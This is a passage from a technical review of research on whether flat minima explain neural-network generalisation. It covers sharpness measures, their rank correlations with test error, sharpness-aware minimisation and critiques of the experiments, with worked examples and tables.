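Each pair of models contributes 1 if the sharper model has the higher test error, and −1 if it has the lower one. $\tau$ is the sum of these contributions divided by the number of pairs, so it lies between −1 and 1.

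Take four invented models that differ in learning rate and in whether training used data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images).

| Model | Learning rate | Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | No | 1 | 7% |
| B | 0.01 | No | 2 | 8% |
| C | 0.1 | Yes | 3 | 4% |
| D | 0.01 | Yes | 4 | 5% |

B is sharper than A and makes more errors, and D is sharper than C and makes more errors. In each of the other four pairs, the sharper model makes fewer errors. The coefficient is therefore $(2-4)/6=-0.33$.

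A small sample of models can produce a sizeable correlation by chance. If sharpness and test error are unrelated, $\tau$ is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for 25 models, 0.10 for 50 and 0.05 for 200.

Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses that such data can test. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness and test error are highly correlated. The weak one is only that the flattest models generalise well, so sharp models may generalise well too. The example contradicts both, since the flattest model, A, has the second-highest error.

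### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) carried out the first large study of this kind in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common hyperparameters (settings the experimenter chooses, such as batch size), and compared more than 40 measures as predictors of generalisation. Measures of flatness did better than those based on weight norms, margins (how clearly the right class beats the others) or the course of training. The VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity, correlated negatively with generalisation, although it appears in valid upper bounds on test error.

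Hoping to get closer to causes, Jiang and colleagues also used a "granulated" coefficient. For each hyperparameter, they calculated $\tau$ among models that differ only in that hyperparameter, and averaged the results. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the scores of two measures that combine sharpness with the norm of the weights. The one based on worst-case sharpness scored 0.398, and the one based on average sharpness scored 0.360. A coefficient of 0.398 means ranking about 70% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Leaving out the weight norm made little difference.

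An average can hide how a measure behaves in particular settings. In the four-model example, the coefficient is 1 when only the learning rate varies (A with B, C with D) and −1 when only augmentation varies (A with C, B with D), so the average is 0. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to Jiang's method in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They argue for distributional robustness, which requires a measure to perform well in all the settings considered, including the worst one. Judged by its worst setting, the measure in the example scores −1. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which describes a contest to find better measures, also notes that many measures work on only one dataset or track only one type of hyperparameter change.

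### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Jiang's networks had no skip connections and classified small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test on more modern models, using adaptive sharpness, which scales the change to each weight by that weight's size. For the image models trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, they searched for the change of at most 0.2% to every weight that raised the loss most, with and without normalised logits. They compared only models with the same architecture and training examples, because the geometric argument for flatness concerns different points on one landscape.

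| Models | Number | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | No clear relation with normalised logits, negative without |
| CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful relation on ImageNet, negative on altered test sets |
| BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 50 | At most 0.04 |
| 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 | 200 trained | 0.30 in one version, −0.36 in the other |
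| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 trained | −0.68 without normalised logits |

The 56 vision transformers had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, a range wide enough to test whether sharpness predicts error. With normalised logits, sharpness separated the models trained with random deactivation of units or layers from those trained without it, but the two groups did not differ systematically in test error. Without normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the highest error. Models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet generalised much better, although their sharpness was similar or higher.

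One set of models contained the original CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned with randomly chosen hyperparameters. The flatter versions consistently made more errors on sketches, artistic renderings and unusually difficult photographs.

The BERT models classified whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the classifier and the order of the data. Their accuracy was nearly the same on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of sentences built to expose faulty shortcuts. Sharpness did not predict which models would fail on that set. The largest correlation was 0.04, well within what chance would produce with 50 models.

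These results may be so much worse than Jiang's because of the use of transformers, the larger datasets, or training that stopped short of a minimum. Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly measures the slope of the loss instead of its curvature. To examine all three possibilities, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained both residual networks and transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only models with at most 1% training error. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness at several radii and still found no support for either hypothesis.

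### Subgroups and the learning rate

The residual networks on CIFAR-10 showed a strong positive correlation only within subgroups that used the same augmentation and the same mixup setting (mixup trains a network on blends of two images). Between subgroups, the ranking by sharpness was often wrong. The invented models A to D show the same pattern, with perfect agreement within each augmentation group and a negative correlation overall. A study that varied only the learning rate would have found strong support for the flat-minimum hypothesis.

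The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within subgroups. Some had the same test error despite a tenfold difference in sharpness.

For both architectures, sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, most clearly within subgroups. The link between curvature and learning rate seen at the edge of stability therefore extends to a sharpness measure that ignores weight scale. This link also explains why the correlation between sharpness and generalisation changes sign. Larger learning rates often help residual networks trained from scratch, so flatter networks generalise better. In fine-tuning, a large learning rate can destroy useful features that CLIP learned from its much larger pretraining dataset, so the flatter versions do worse on unfamiliar images.

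A shared cause can easily produce correlations of the size that Jiang reported. Suppose that higher learning rates reduce both sharpness and test error, each with an ordinary correlation of −0.8, and that nothing else connects the two. Their correlation with each other is then $0.8^2=0.64$. For normally distributed quantities, this corresponds to

$$\tau=\frac2\pi\arcsin(0.64)\approx0.44,$$

which is higher than either score that Cheng and colleagues quote. If higher learning rates raise the test error instead, $\tau$ becomes −0.44.

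The granulated coefficient doesn't solve this problem, because even with the other hyperparameters held fixed, the one that varies can still affect sharpness and test error separately. Testing several hyperparameters adds less evidence than it seems to, because learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay all change the amount of noise in SGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that studies which vary these settings mostly measure the same trend several times.

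A high learning rate could still improve generalisation by lowering sharpness. If so, differences in sharpness from other sources should also predict test error. The BERT models provide the cleanest test because they all had the same hyperparameters, and their sharpness did not predict test error. However, they are only one set of fine-tuned models, and the result may not hold for training from scratch. Andriushchenko and colleagues add that the best sharpness measure depends on the data even in diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to solve by hand.

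### Flat solutions to noisy data

In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of networks and compared local curvature with more global properties of the landscape. They recorded the top eigenvalue and trace of the Hessian, searched for low-loss curves connecting separately trained networks, and measured how similar those networks' outputs were.

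In one experiment, between 2.5% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with wrong ones. Once the training loss was small, the trace hardly depended on how many labels were wrong. A network can therefore memorise false labels, generalise badly and still lie in a very flat region. The likely reason is that cross-entropy flattens as a network becomes confident, whether or not the labels it has learned are correct.

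The trace also failed in other comparisons:

- Increasing the training set from 5,000 to 50,000 images improved test accuracy but raised the trace.
- Wide networks with very little weight decay had extremely small traces, although weight decay usually improves generalisation.
- With 10% wrong labels, some narrow networks did best in sharp regions where the training loss was still well above zero. Smaller batches kept them there, while larger batches led to flatter solutions with near-zero training loss and lower test accuracy.

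Changing the labels or the number of images also changes the landscape, so those comparisons don't test whether flatter solutions on the same landscape generalise better. Comparing batch sizes in narrow networks keeps the landscape fixed, and the result was evidence against the flat-minimum hypothesis.

Test accuracy was highest when curvature was low, low-loss curves connected the trained networks, and the networks gave similar outputs. Wrong labels made the connections worse but barely affected the Hessian trace. Adding training images also made the connections worse, but it improved accuracy. Only the similarity of outputs followed accuracy in that experiment, which is somewhat expected because networks that are right about most images have to agree on most of them.

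Yang and colleagues suspect that the link found earlier between sharpness and generalisation "may be correlative and not causative". Most published experiments use reasonably good networks and clean data, so they leave out many cases where flat solutions are poor.

### Language models with equal loss

Comparing models with the same loss rules out loss as the explanation for differences in their performance. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared language models that had all reached the lowest possible pre-training loss on simplified datasets. The models still performed differently on downstream tasks, the new tasks to which one adapts a pre-trained model. Training for longer after the loss had converged, using a larger model, and using a different training algorithm each produced such differences. Among these models, flatness correlated strongly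 with downstream performance, and the flattest model transferred best.

This result avoids the objection that flatness cannot matter when two networks compute the same function. Two language models can assign the same probabilities to every text but represent the text differently in their inner layers. Adapting a model to a new task reuses those layers, so differences that don't affect the pre-training loss can affect how well it does on that task.

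Liu and colleagues also prove that the ordinary batch noise in SGD biases it towards flatter minima in language models. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues, who find that SGD can be biased towards sharper solutions when some outputs have noisier labels than others. The loss function may explain the difference. When a model trained on cross-entropy predicts the true probabilities, the average squared length of the single-example gradients equals the trace of the Hessian, so minimising these gradient fluctuations also minimises the trace. In Xu and colleagues' example, which uses squared error, uneven label noise breaks this equality.

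The experiments still don't isolate the effect of flatness. Longer training, a larger model and a different algorithm might each improve the inner layers in other ways and lower the curvature as a side effect. The simplified datasets also allowed the models to reach the lowest possible loss, which doesn't happen with ordinary text.

### Rényi sharpness

One response to the weak correlations is to measure a different property of the Hessian. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose that the unevenness of the eigenvalues matters more than their size. They take the Hessian for one layer, divide each eigenvalue by the trace to get shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and compute

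$$R_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

This is the negative of the Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly shares are spread. The order $\alpha$ is a positive number other than 1, and higher orders give more weight to the largest eigenvalues. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, two eigenvalues of 1 give $R=-0.69$, while eigenvalues of 100 and 1 give $R=-0.18$, which counts as sharper. Two eigenvalues of 1,000 also give $R=-0.69$, because $R$ depends only on each eigenvalue's share of the total.

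Multiplying a whole layer by a positive number and dividing another layer by it leaves $R_\alpha$ unchanged. Rescaling a single hidden unit does change $R_\alpha$, because it changes only part of the layer's curvature and so alters the shares.

The tests covered residual networks and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, residual networks on CIFAR-100, and a residual network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The networks differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and optimiser. Rényi sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than the trace, the norm of the weights, adaptive sharpness and several other measures did.

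Zhang, Sun and Liu tried about 30 values of the order $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 and chose the one that gave the highest correlation. They gave adaptive sharpness a similar advantage by choosing the best of 13 radii, but the trace and the weight norm have no setting to adjust. They also propose a rule that predicts from the shape of the spectrum whether the best order is above or below 1. The rule was right in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, which makes the choice of order less arbitrary. A stronger test would fix the order by this rule and then measure the correlation on new networks.

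The paper's two theoretical bounds add little support. The entropy of $N$ shares is at most $\ln N$, which is 13.8 for a layer with a million weights. In the first bound, the entropy appears only in the factor $e^{-\text{entropy}/N}$, so it can change that factor by at most 0.0014%. In the second, with 50,000 training examples, it can change the bound on the loss by less than 0.01.

One of the paper's secondary results is weak evidence against the volume hypothesis. The logarithm of the Hessian's determinant correlated negatively with the generalisation gap in all six tasks, with coefficients from −0.20 to −0.61. The volume of a quadratic basin is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so basins with larger volumes tended to have larger gaps, whereas the hypothesis predicts smaller ones. The evidence is weak because the determinant depends on the scale of the weights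 and on a vast number of eigenvalues near zero, which are hard to estimate.

### Sharpness and complexity together

The PAC-Bayes bound suggested that flatness matters only relative to the size of the weights. Cheng and colleagues therefore test sharpness and complexity together, without combining them in a formula. They compare only pairs of models where one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity. That model should also have the smaller generalisation gap, and the contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which it doesn't.

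Suppose the invented models A, B, C and D have complexities of 3, 4, 1 and 2, and their gaps rank in the same order as their test errors. Only the pairs A–B and C–D are comparable, and both match the prediction, so the contradiction rate is 0%, although $\tau$ for sharpness alone is −0.33. The method can reveal a relationship that does not show up in sharpness alone, but it leaves out the other four pairs.

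The table gives contradiction rates for two measures of sharpness and two of complexity. "Curvature" is the trace of the Hessian rescaled by the size of the weights. "Large noise" is the average rise in loss when each weight is given random noise with a standard deviation of half the weight's size. The function norm is the overall size of the class scores on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average score.

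| Networks | Curvature, weight norm | Large noise, weight norm | Curvature, function norm | Large noise, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| The same without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 13-layer VGG without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| Wide residual network without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |
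| Four architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sharpness and complexity together explain generalisation well in most settings, and that the size of the perturbation matters much more than the choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue. None of their 16 pairs of measures explained generalisation well for the wide residual network without batch normalisation.

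These results support a claim about robustness over a wide region of weight space more than a claim about curvature. Noise half the size of a weight moves the network far outside the region where the Hessian describes the loss. In networks without batch normalisation, curvature paired with the weight norm did little better than guessing.

The function norm may also succeed partly because Cheng and colleagues define the gap it predicts as test loss minus training loss. Enlarging the scores of a well-trained classifier can raise this gap without changing any predicted class. The function norm rises with the scores, so it can predict the gap without predicting how many new examples the network gets wrong.

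### The sharpness dimension

At the edge of stability, training at a constant learning rate $\eta$ doesn't settle at a single point. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies the whole set of weights that training keeps visiting, called an attractor. If two copies of a network differ slightly along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, one step of gradient descent multiplies the difference by $|1-\eta\lambda|$. The difference grows if $\lambda$ is negative or above the stability limit $2/\eta$, and shrinks if $\lambda$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$.

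The sharpness dimension estimates how many dimensions the attractor fills:

1. For each batch, calculate the growth factors and rank them from largest to smallest.
2. Let $\ell_k$ be the average logarithm of the $k$-th largest factor. The formal definition uses the largest value found anywhere on the attractor, while the experiments use one trained network.
3. Add $\ell_1,\ell_2,\dots$ in order, and let $j$ be the last position at which the sum is not negative.
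4. Compute
$$D=j+\frac{\ell_1+\dots+\ell_j}{|\ell_{j+1}|}.$$

A network with three weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and eigenvalues of 220, 50 and 10 has growth factors of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their logarithms, from largest to smallest, are 0.182, −0.105 and −0.693. The first two add up to 0.077 and all three to −0.616, so $D=2+0.077/0.693=2.11$. Small areas can grow but volumes shrink, so the attractor has fewer than three dimensions.

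The theorem assumes a loss between 0 and $B$ that changes at a limited rate $K$ as the weights move, along with several conditions on the attractor. With high probability, the largest difference between test and training loss on the attractor is at most

$$2K\delta+2B\sqrt{\frac{4D\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\text{further terms},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is a sufficiently small distance. One of the further terms measures how strongly the attractor depends on the training data. With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the second term alone exceeds $B$ once $D$ is above about 800.

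Large networks are far beyond that point. A direction with zero curvature has a growth factor of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so it adds a full dimension to $D$. If 99% of the directions in a network with 124 million weights were flat, $D$ would be at least 122 million. The measure could still rank networks correctly, but the theorem would give no guarantee about their test loss.

Tuci and colleagues first tested the full sharpness dimension on 25 small networks trained on MNIST with different learning rates and batch sizes. It correlated most strongly with the generalisation gap, while the largest growth factor alone had a weak negative correlation. On networks with 278,800 weights, several measures did about equally well when only the learning rate or only the batch size varied. The sharpness dimension did better than the others only when they compared all the networks together. Since its formula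 includes the learning rate, some of this advantage may come from the learning rate rather than the landscape.

They also followed single runs that showed grokking, in which test accuracy rises suddenly long after the network has fitted its training data. In one run, the dimension fell sharply as test accuracy jumped, while the other measures declined steadily. Such correlations within a run are easy to get, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will appear related.

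The largest test used a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained from scratch on a small collection of Wikipedia text. It covered 25 hyperparameter combinations for SGD, 25 for SGD with momentum and 36 for AdamW (Adam with weight decay). Across the three optimisers, smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlation with the generalisation gap. Ordinary sharpness, measured by the top eigenvalue, was unreliable. Under AdamW its correlation with the gap was strongly negative, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps.

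A small generalisation gap doesn't necessarily mean a good model. The formula for the dimension describes the steps of plain gradient descent and doesn't cover AdamW's rescaled steps. Tuci and colleagues leave the extension to adaptive optimisers for future work.

The two AdamW results may not be independent. For eigenvalues between 0 and $1/\eta$, higher curvature makes differences shrink faster and so lowers the dimension. If most of the curvature lay in that range, sharper models would have lower dimensions. Then the negative correlation for sharpness and the positive correlation for the dimension would partly be the same finding.

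## Training that pushes models towards or away from flat solutions

If flat solutions generalise better because they are flat, making a solution flatter should lower its test error, and making it sharper should raise it. Correlations between sharpness and test error across trained models can't establish this, because settings such as the learning rate affect both. Several groups have therefore changed the training method to push networks towards or away from flat solutions.

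### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known method comes from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|d\|\le\rho}L(w+d).$$

The inner maximum equals the ordinary loss plus the worst-case rise nearby, so SAM tries to reduce both. Finding the true maximum at every update would take far too long. SAM instead treats the loss as linear over this short distance, which puts the worst point straight uphill. One update works as follows:

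1. Draw a batch and compute the gradient $g$ of its loss at the current weights $w$.
2. Move uphill to $w+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at that point.
4. Go back to $w$ and take an ordinary SGD step with the second gradient.

This ignores that the uphill point moves when $w$ changes. When Foret and colleagues included the missing term in an initial experiment, the results got worse.

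Suppose SAM trains the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ from $(2,\,0.51)$, with $\rho=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$. The gradient at the starting point is $(0.01,\,0.04)$, but at the uphill point $(2.025,\,0.607)$ it is $(0.139,\,0.463)$. The SAM step therefore moves the weights across the valley floor to $(1.986,\,0.464)$ and reduces $a^2-b^2$ from 3.740 to 3.730. Later steps keep crossing the valley and shrink this difference by about 0.3% each, so the weights drift towards $(1,1)$ and the top eigenvalue falls from above 4 to about 2.

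*The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* describes the same combination of a large bounce and a small drift towards lower curvature. The drift resembles self-stabilisation at the edge of stability, but SAM produces it at learning rates well below the stability limit. The paper lists the link between wide minima and performance on new data as its most important open problem.

### Accuracy, cost and current use

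SAM needs two gradients per update, so it takes about twice as much computation as SGD. For a fair comparison on CIFAR, Foret and colleagues also trained the networks without SAM for twice as many epochs and reported the better of the two results. The table gives test errors. The ImageNet errors are for the training length that worked best for each method.

| Network and data | Without SAM | With SAM |
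|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| PyramidNet (a residual network that widens with depth), CIFAR-100 | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet with strong regularisation and augmentation, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| 152-layer residual network, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 11.8% | 11.4% |

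SAM's gain over SGD was small where the training recipe already included strong regularisation, and largest when training labels were wrong. After Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, a 32-layer residual network classified 77.9% of clean test images correctly with SAM and 26.2% with SGD. Mixup, which trains on blended images, reached 70.2%.

SAM also made the solutions flatter. In a wide residual network without batch normalisation, the top eigenvalue ended at about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM. SAM therefore changes both flatness and test error, as the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts, but this doesn't show that one change caused the other.

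Researchers have since developed many variants of SAM. *ASAM* scales the perturbation to the size of each weight. Faster versions perturb only some of the weights, apply SAM only at some steps, or compute the two gradients in parallel. Other methods directly penalise the trace or the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. Researchers still usually compare new methods with SAM. For example, *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the direction that lowers an upper bound on the top eigenvalue. Training with this formula gave solutions about as flat as SAM's, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

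SAM has improved vision transformers and some language-processing models, but studies of GPT-style language models report limited benefits. These models usually see each training example only once, so they have less opportunity to memorise it and a smaller generalisation gap to close. SAM also halves the number of updates that a fixed amount of computation allows.

### Small groups of examples

In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) argue that neither convergence to flat minima nor the PAC-Bayes bound that Foret and colleagues used to motivate SAM fully explains its success. The proof of the bound averages over random changes to the weights. Replacing this average with the worst case keeps the bound valid but makes it looser, so the bound gives no reason to prefer SAM to training with random noise.

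To find out which part of the method matters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three kinds of perturbation. Random perturbations helped only marginally, and perturbations in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole training set didn't help substantially either. Only perturbations computed separately for each group of 128 examples gave a large improvement. This is hard to explain with the flat-minimum hypothesis, because the whole-training-set version is the one that targets the sharpness of the training loss.

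The difference appears in a model with one weight $w$ and two examples whose losses are $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$. At $w=0$ their gradients cancel, and the average loss is at its minimum. Moving $w$ by 0.1 raises the average loss by only 0.005. If each example instead gets its own worst perturbation of size 0.1, each loss rises by 0.105. For a small radius $\rho$, the rise for a single example is roughly $\rho$ times the length of its gradient. Sharpness computed on small groups therefore depends heavily on how much the gradients differ between examples, and they can differ greatly even where the training loss is flat.

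Foret and colleagues call this quantity $m$-sharpness, where $m$ is the number of examples in a group. They had already found that models generalised better when trained with smaller groups, and that $m$-sharpness correlated better with the generalisation gap when $m$ was small.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled out two simpler explanations for the advantage of small groups. The first was that a single uphill step finds the worst point more accurately for a small group, but taking ten steps instead of one did not noticeably improve the test error. The second was that small groups change how batch normalisation works, but they still helped in networks with group normalisation, which normalises each example separately.

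Even $m$-sharpness doesn't rank solutions reliably. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared four ways of training the same network, all of which used the same weight decay and reached zero training error.

| Training | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size 1,024, SGD | 7.14% | 29.53% |
| Batch size 1,024, SAM | 6.80% | 28.31% |
| Batch size 128, SGD | 6.17% | 25.06% |
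| Batch size 128, SAM | 5.16% | 23.61% |

At each batch size, SAM found a flatter solution than SGD did, with a lower test error. But the large-batch SAM solution was flatter than the small-batch SGD solution and had a higher test error. Sharpness did not rank all four solutions in order of test error at any perturbation radius.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton similarly report in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that the top eigenvalue and the test error did not consistently change together. A short review of the field by Taleghani and colleagues mentions experiments in which a higher top eigenvalue sometimes went with a smaller generalisation gap.

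Part of the confusion comes from the word "sharpness". In *How Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimizes Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) point out that SAM involves three definitions of it: the one SAM is meant to reduce, the one the algorithm uses because it takes less compute, and the one used to prove its generalisation guarantee. The differences between them can lead to significantly different results in practice.

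### Grokking and a reward for sharpness

The opposite experiment is to make solutions sharper and see whether they generalise worse. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, began with grokking, in which a network starts to generalise only after it has fitted the training data, often tens or hundreds of thousands of steps later. This delay lets researchers see which properties of the network change when generalisation begins.

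Han and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic such as addition modulo a fixed number, where the result wraps around as hours do on a clock. They used half of the examples for training and half for validation, and tracked relative flatness, $\kappa$, in the final layer. A higher $\kappa$ means a sharper solution. It stayed high while the network memorised the training examples, then fell steeply at about the time validation accuracy rose.

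They also tracked neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather around a single point. This began earlier, during memorisation. When they penalised this clustering in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the clusters spread out but accuracy stayed the same, so neural collapse is not necessary for generalisation.

To test flatness, they subtracted a multiple of $\kappa$ from the training loss, which rewards the network for being sharp. Training accuracy still approached 100%, but validation accuracy fell:

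| Network and data | Ordinary training | Reward for sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| Vision transformer, 100 ImageNet classes | 42% | 38% |
| TinyBERT, sentiment of sentences | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2, sentiment of sentences | 45% | 37% |

When Han and colleagues removed the reward partway through training, validation accuracy rose to about its normal level. On CIFAR-10, $\kappa$ fell from 2,210 to 1.9. They conclude that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation.

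However, the reward also acts directly on the network's confidence. Han and colleagues replaced $\kappa$ with its simpler upper bound, $\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,(1-\sum_c p_c^2)$, which a network can raise with larger output weights $W$ or less confident predictions. To keep training stable, they fixed the feature length $\|h\|$ at 1 and, on CIFAR-10, capped $\|W\|$ at 50. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the last factor can't exceed 0.9 and the largest possible value of the bound is $2{,}500\times0.9=2{,}250$.

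The reported 2,210 is 98% of that maximum. By this formula, the network's output weights must have been close to the cap, and the probability it gave its most likely class can have averaged no more than about 22%. (Han and colleagues halve the class scores when computing the reward, which makes the probabilities more even.) The vision transformer was at 99.7% of its maximum. The reward had therefore made the "sharp" networks very unsure of their answers on the training data, which could have harmed validation accuracy for reasons unrelated to curvature.

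The recovery may have other causes. When Han and colleagues removed the reward on CIFAR-10, they also raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 before gradually lowering it, added weight decay and stopped fixing the length of the features.

One of their additional experiments weakens the claim that flatness is necessary. With a reward one tenth as strong, $\kappa$ stayed high but validation accuracy was only slightly below the normal 78%. The effect also seems one-sided, since Han and colleagues note that training networks to have a lower $\kappa$ doesn't substantially improve generalisation. They suggest that SGD already favours flat solutions. The asymmetry could mean that flatness beyond a certain level brings no further benefit, or that the reward harmed generalisation in some way other than by raising $\kappa$.

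### Better networks at sharper solutions

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found the reverse pattern with the same measure. They trained image classifiers with and without SAM, weight decay and data augmentation. Each set of runs shared the same starting weights and order of data, and they repeated every comparison with ten random seeds. These are their averages for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10:

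| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

Test accuracy was highest for the sharpest solution and lowest for the flattest. The sharpest networks also did better on corrupted images, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. A network trained on entirely random labels learned nothing useful, yet its $\kappa$ was only 47, which makes it about 60 times flatter by this measure than a network with 88.6% test accuracy.

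Sharper solutions were not always more accurate. With the largest SAM radius, 0.5, $\kappa$ was 4,156 but test accuracy was only 62.9%. With the smallest, 0.0025, the solution was slightly flatter and slightly more accurate than the unregularised one. On TinyImageNet, SAM without other regularisation raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% without making the solution sharper.

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, such as how tightly its decision boundary has to fit between classes. They trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles. Moving the circles closer together made the solutions sharper, but every network still classified all the unseen points correctly. This is good evidence that a network can reach a sharp solution without memorising its training data. However, moving the circles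 changes the data and therefore the landscape, so the experiment doesn't compare sharper and flatter solutions to the same problem.

Differences in confidence could explain much of the CIFAR-10 result. Augmentation makes the training data harder to fit, and a network that is less sure of its training examples has a higher $\kappa$. SAM with a large radius has a similar effect. At a radius of 0.25, $\kappa$ was 4,876 and training accuracy was only about 93%. This explanation would also reconcile the two studies. Han and colleagues reduced confidence with a reward that taught the network nothing about images, while augmentation reduced it by supplying more varied examples. $\kappa$ rose in both cases, but only augmentation improved performance on new data. Mason-Williams and colleagues say that the causal relationship between training method, learned function and sharpness is unresolved.

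Whether SAM appears to flatten solutions also depends on the measure. Foret and colleagues found that SAM lowered the top Hessian eigenvalue, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that it usually raised $\kappa$. When they added SAM to augmentation on CIFAR-10, $\kappa$ rose, but the average change in loss under small weight perturbations fell.

### What a cleaner experiment would hold fixed

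Rescaling the weights changes raw flatness without changing the function, so it can't affect test error. A flatness measure that ignores all such rescalings changes only if the function changes, or at least the way the inner layers represent it. Other properties that might matter for generalisation then change too. SAM changes the path of training and how much gradients differ between examples, and rewarding sharpness changes confidence and the size of the output weights.

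A cleaner experiment would therefore match everything else as closely as possible. The networks would share an architecture, training data, starting weights, order of examples and number of updates. They would also end with the same training loss, similar confidence on each training example and output weights of similar size. Mason-Williams and colleagues matched the starting weights and data order but not the final fit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion matched the training error but not the number of updates or, as far as their comparison shows, the networks' confidence.

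The experimenters would also have to choose one measure of flatness in advance and change it by several unrelated methods. If flatness is the cause, methods that produce the same flatness should produce about the same test error. A control penalty could change confidence and weight size as much as the main intervention does, without changing the chosen measure of flatness. If the control reduced test accuracy just as much, flatness would not be needed to explain the reduction.

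## Simple models in which the link can be proved or refuted

Where experiments can't isolate the effect of flatness, researchers can use small models to prove which solutions are flattest and how well those solutions generalise. A single change to the flatness measure, the loss, the data or the architecture can reverse the result.

### Two measures of one linear model

A diagonal linear network predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs, $\sum_i\beta_ix_i$, but stores each coefficient as a product of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. Each input therefore has its own two-weight network, with its own rescaling symmetry.

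Andriushchenko and colleagues remove the effect of this symmetry by multiplying changes to $u_i$ by $\sqrt{|u_i/v_i|}$ and changes to $v_i$ by $\sqrt{|v_i/u_i|}$. (Their printed definition swaps the two factors, but their result needs them this way round.) They assume uncorrelated inputs of equal size and a training loss of zero. For half the squared error and a small radius $\rho$, the rise in the loss is then

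$$\text{average: }\rho^2\sum_i|\beta_i|,\qquad\text{worst case: }\rho^2\max_i|\beta_i|.$$

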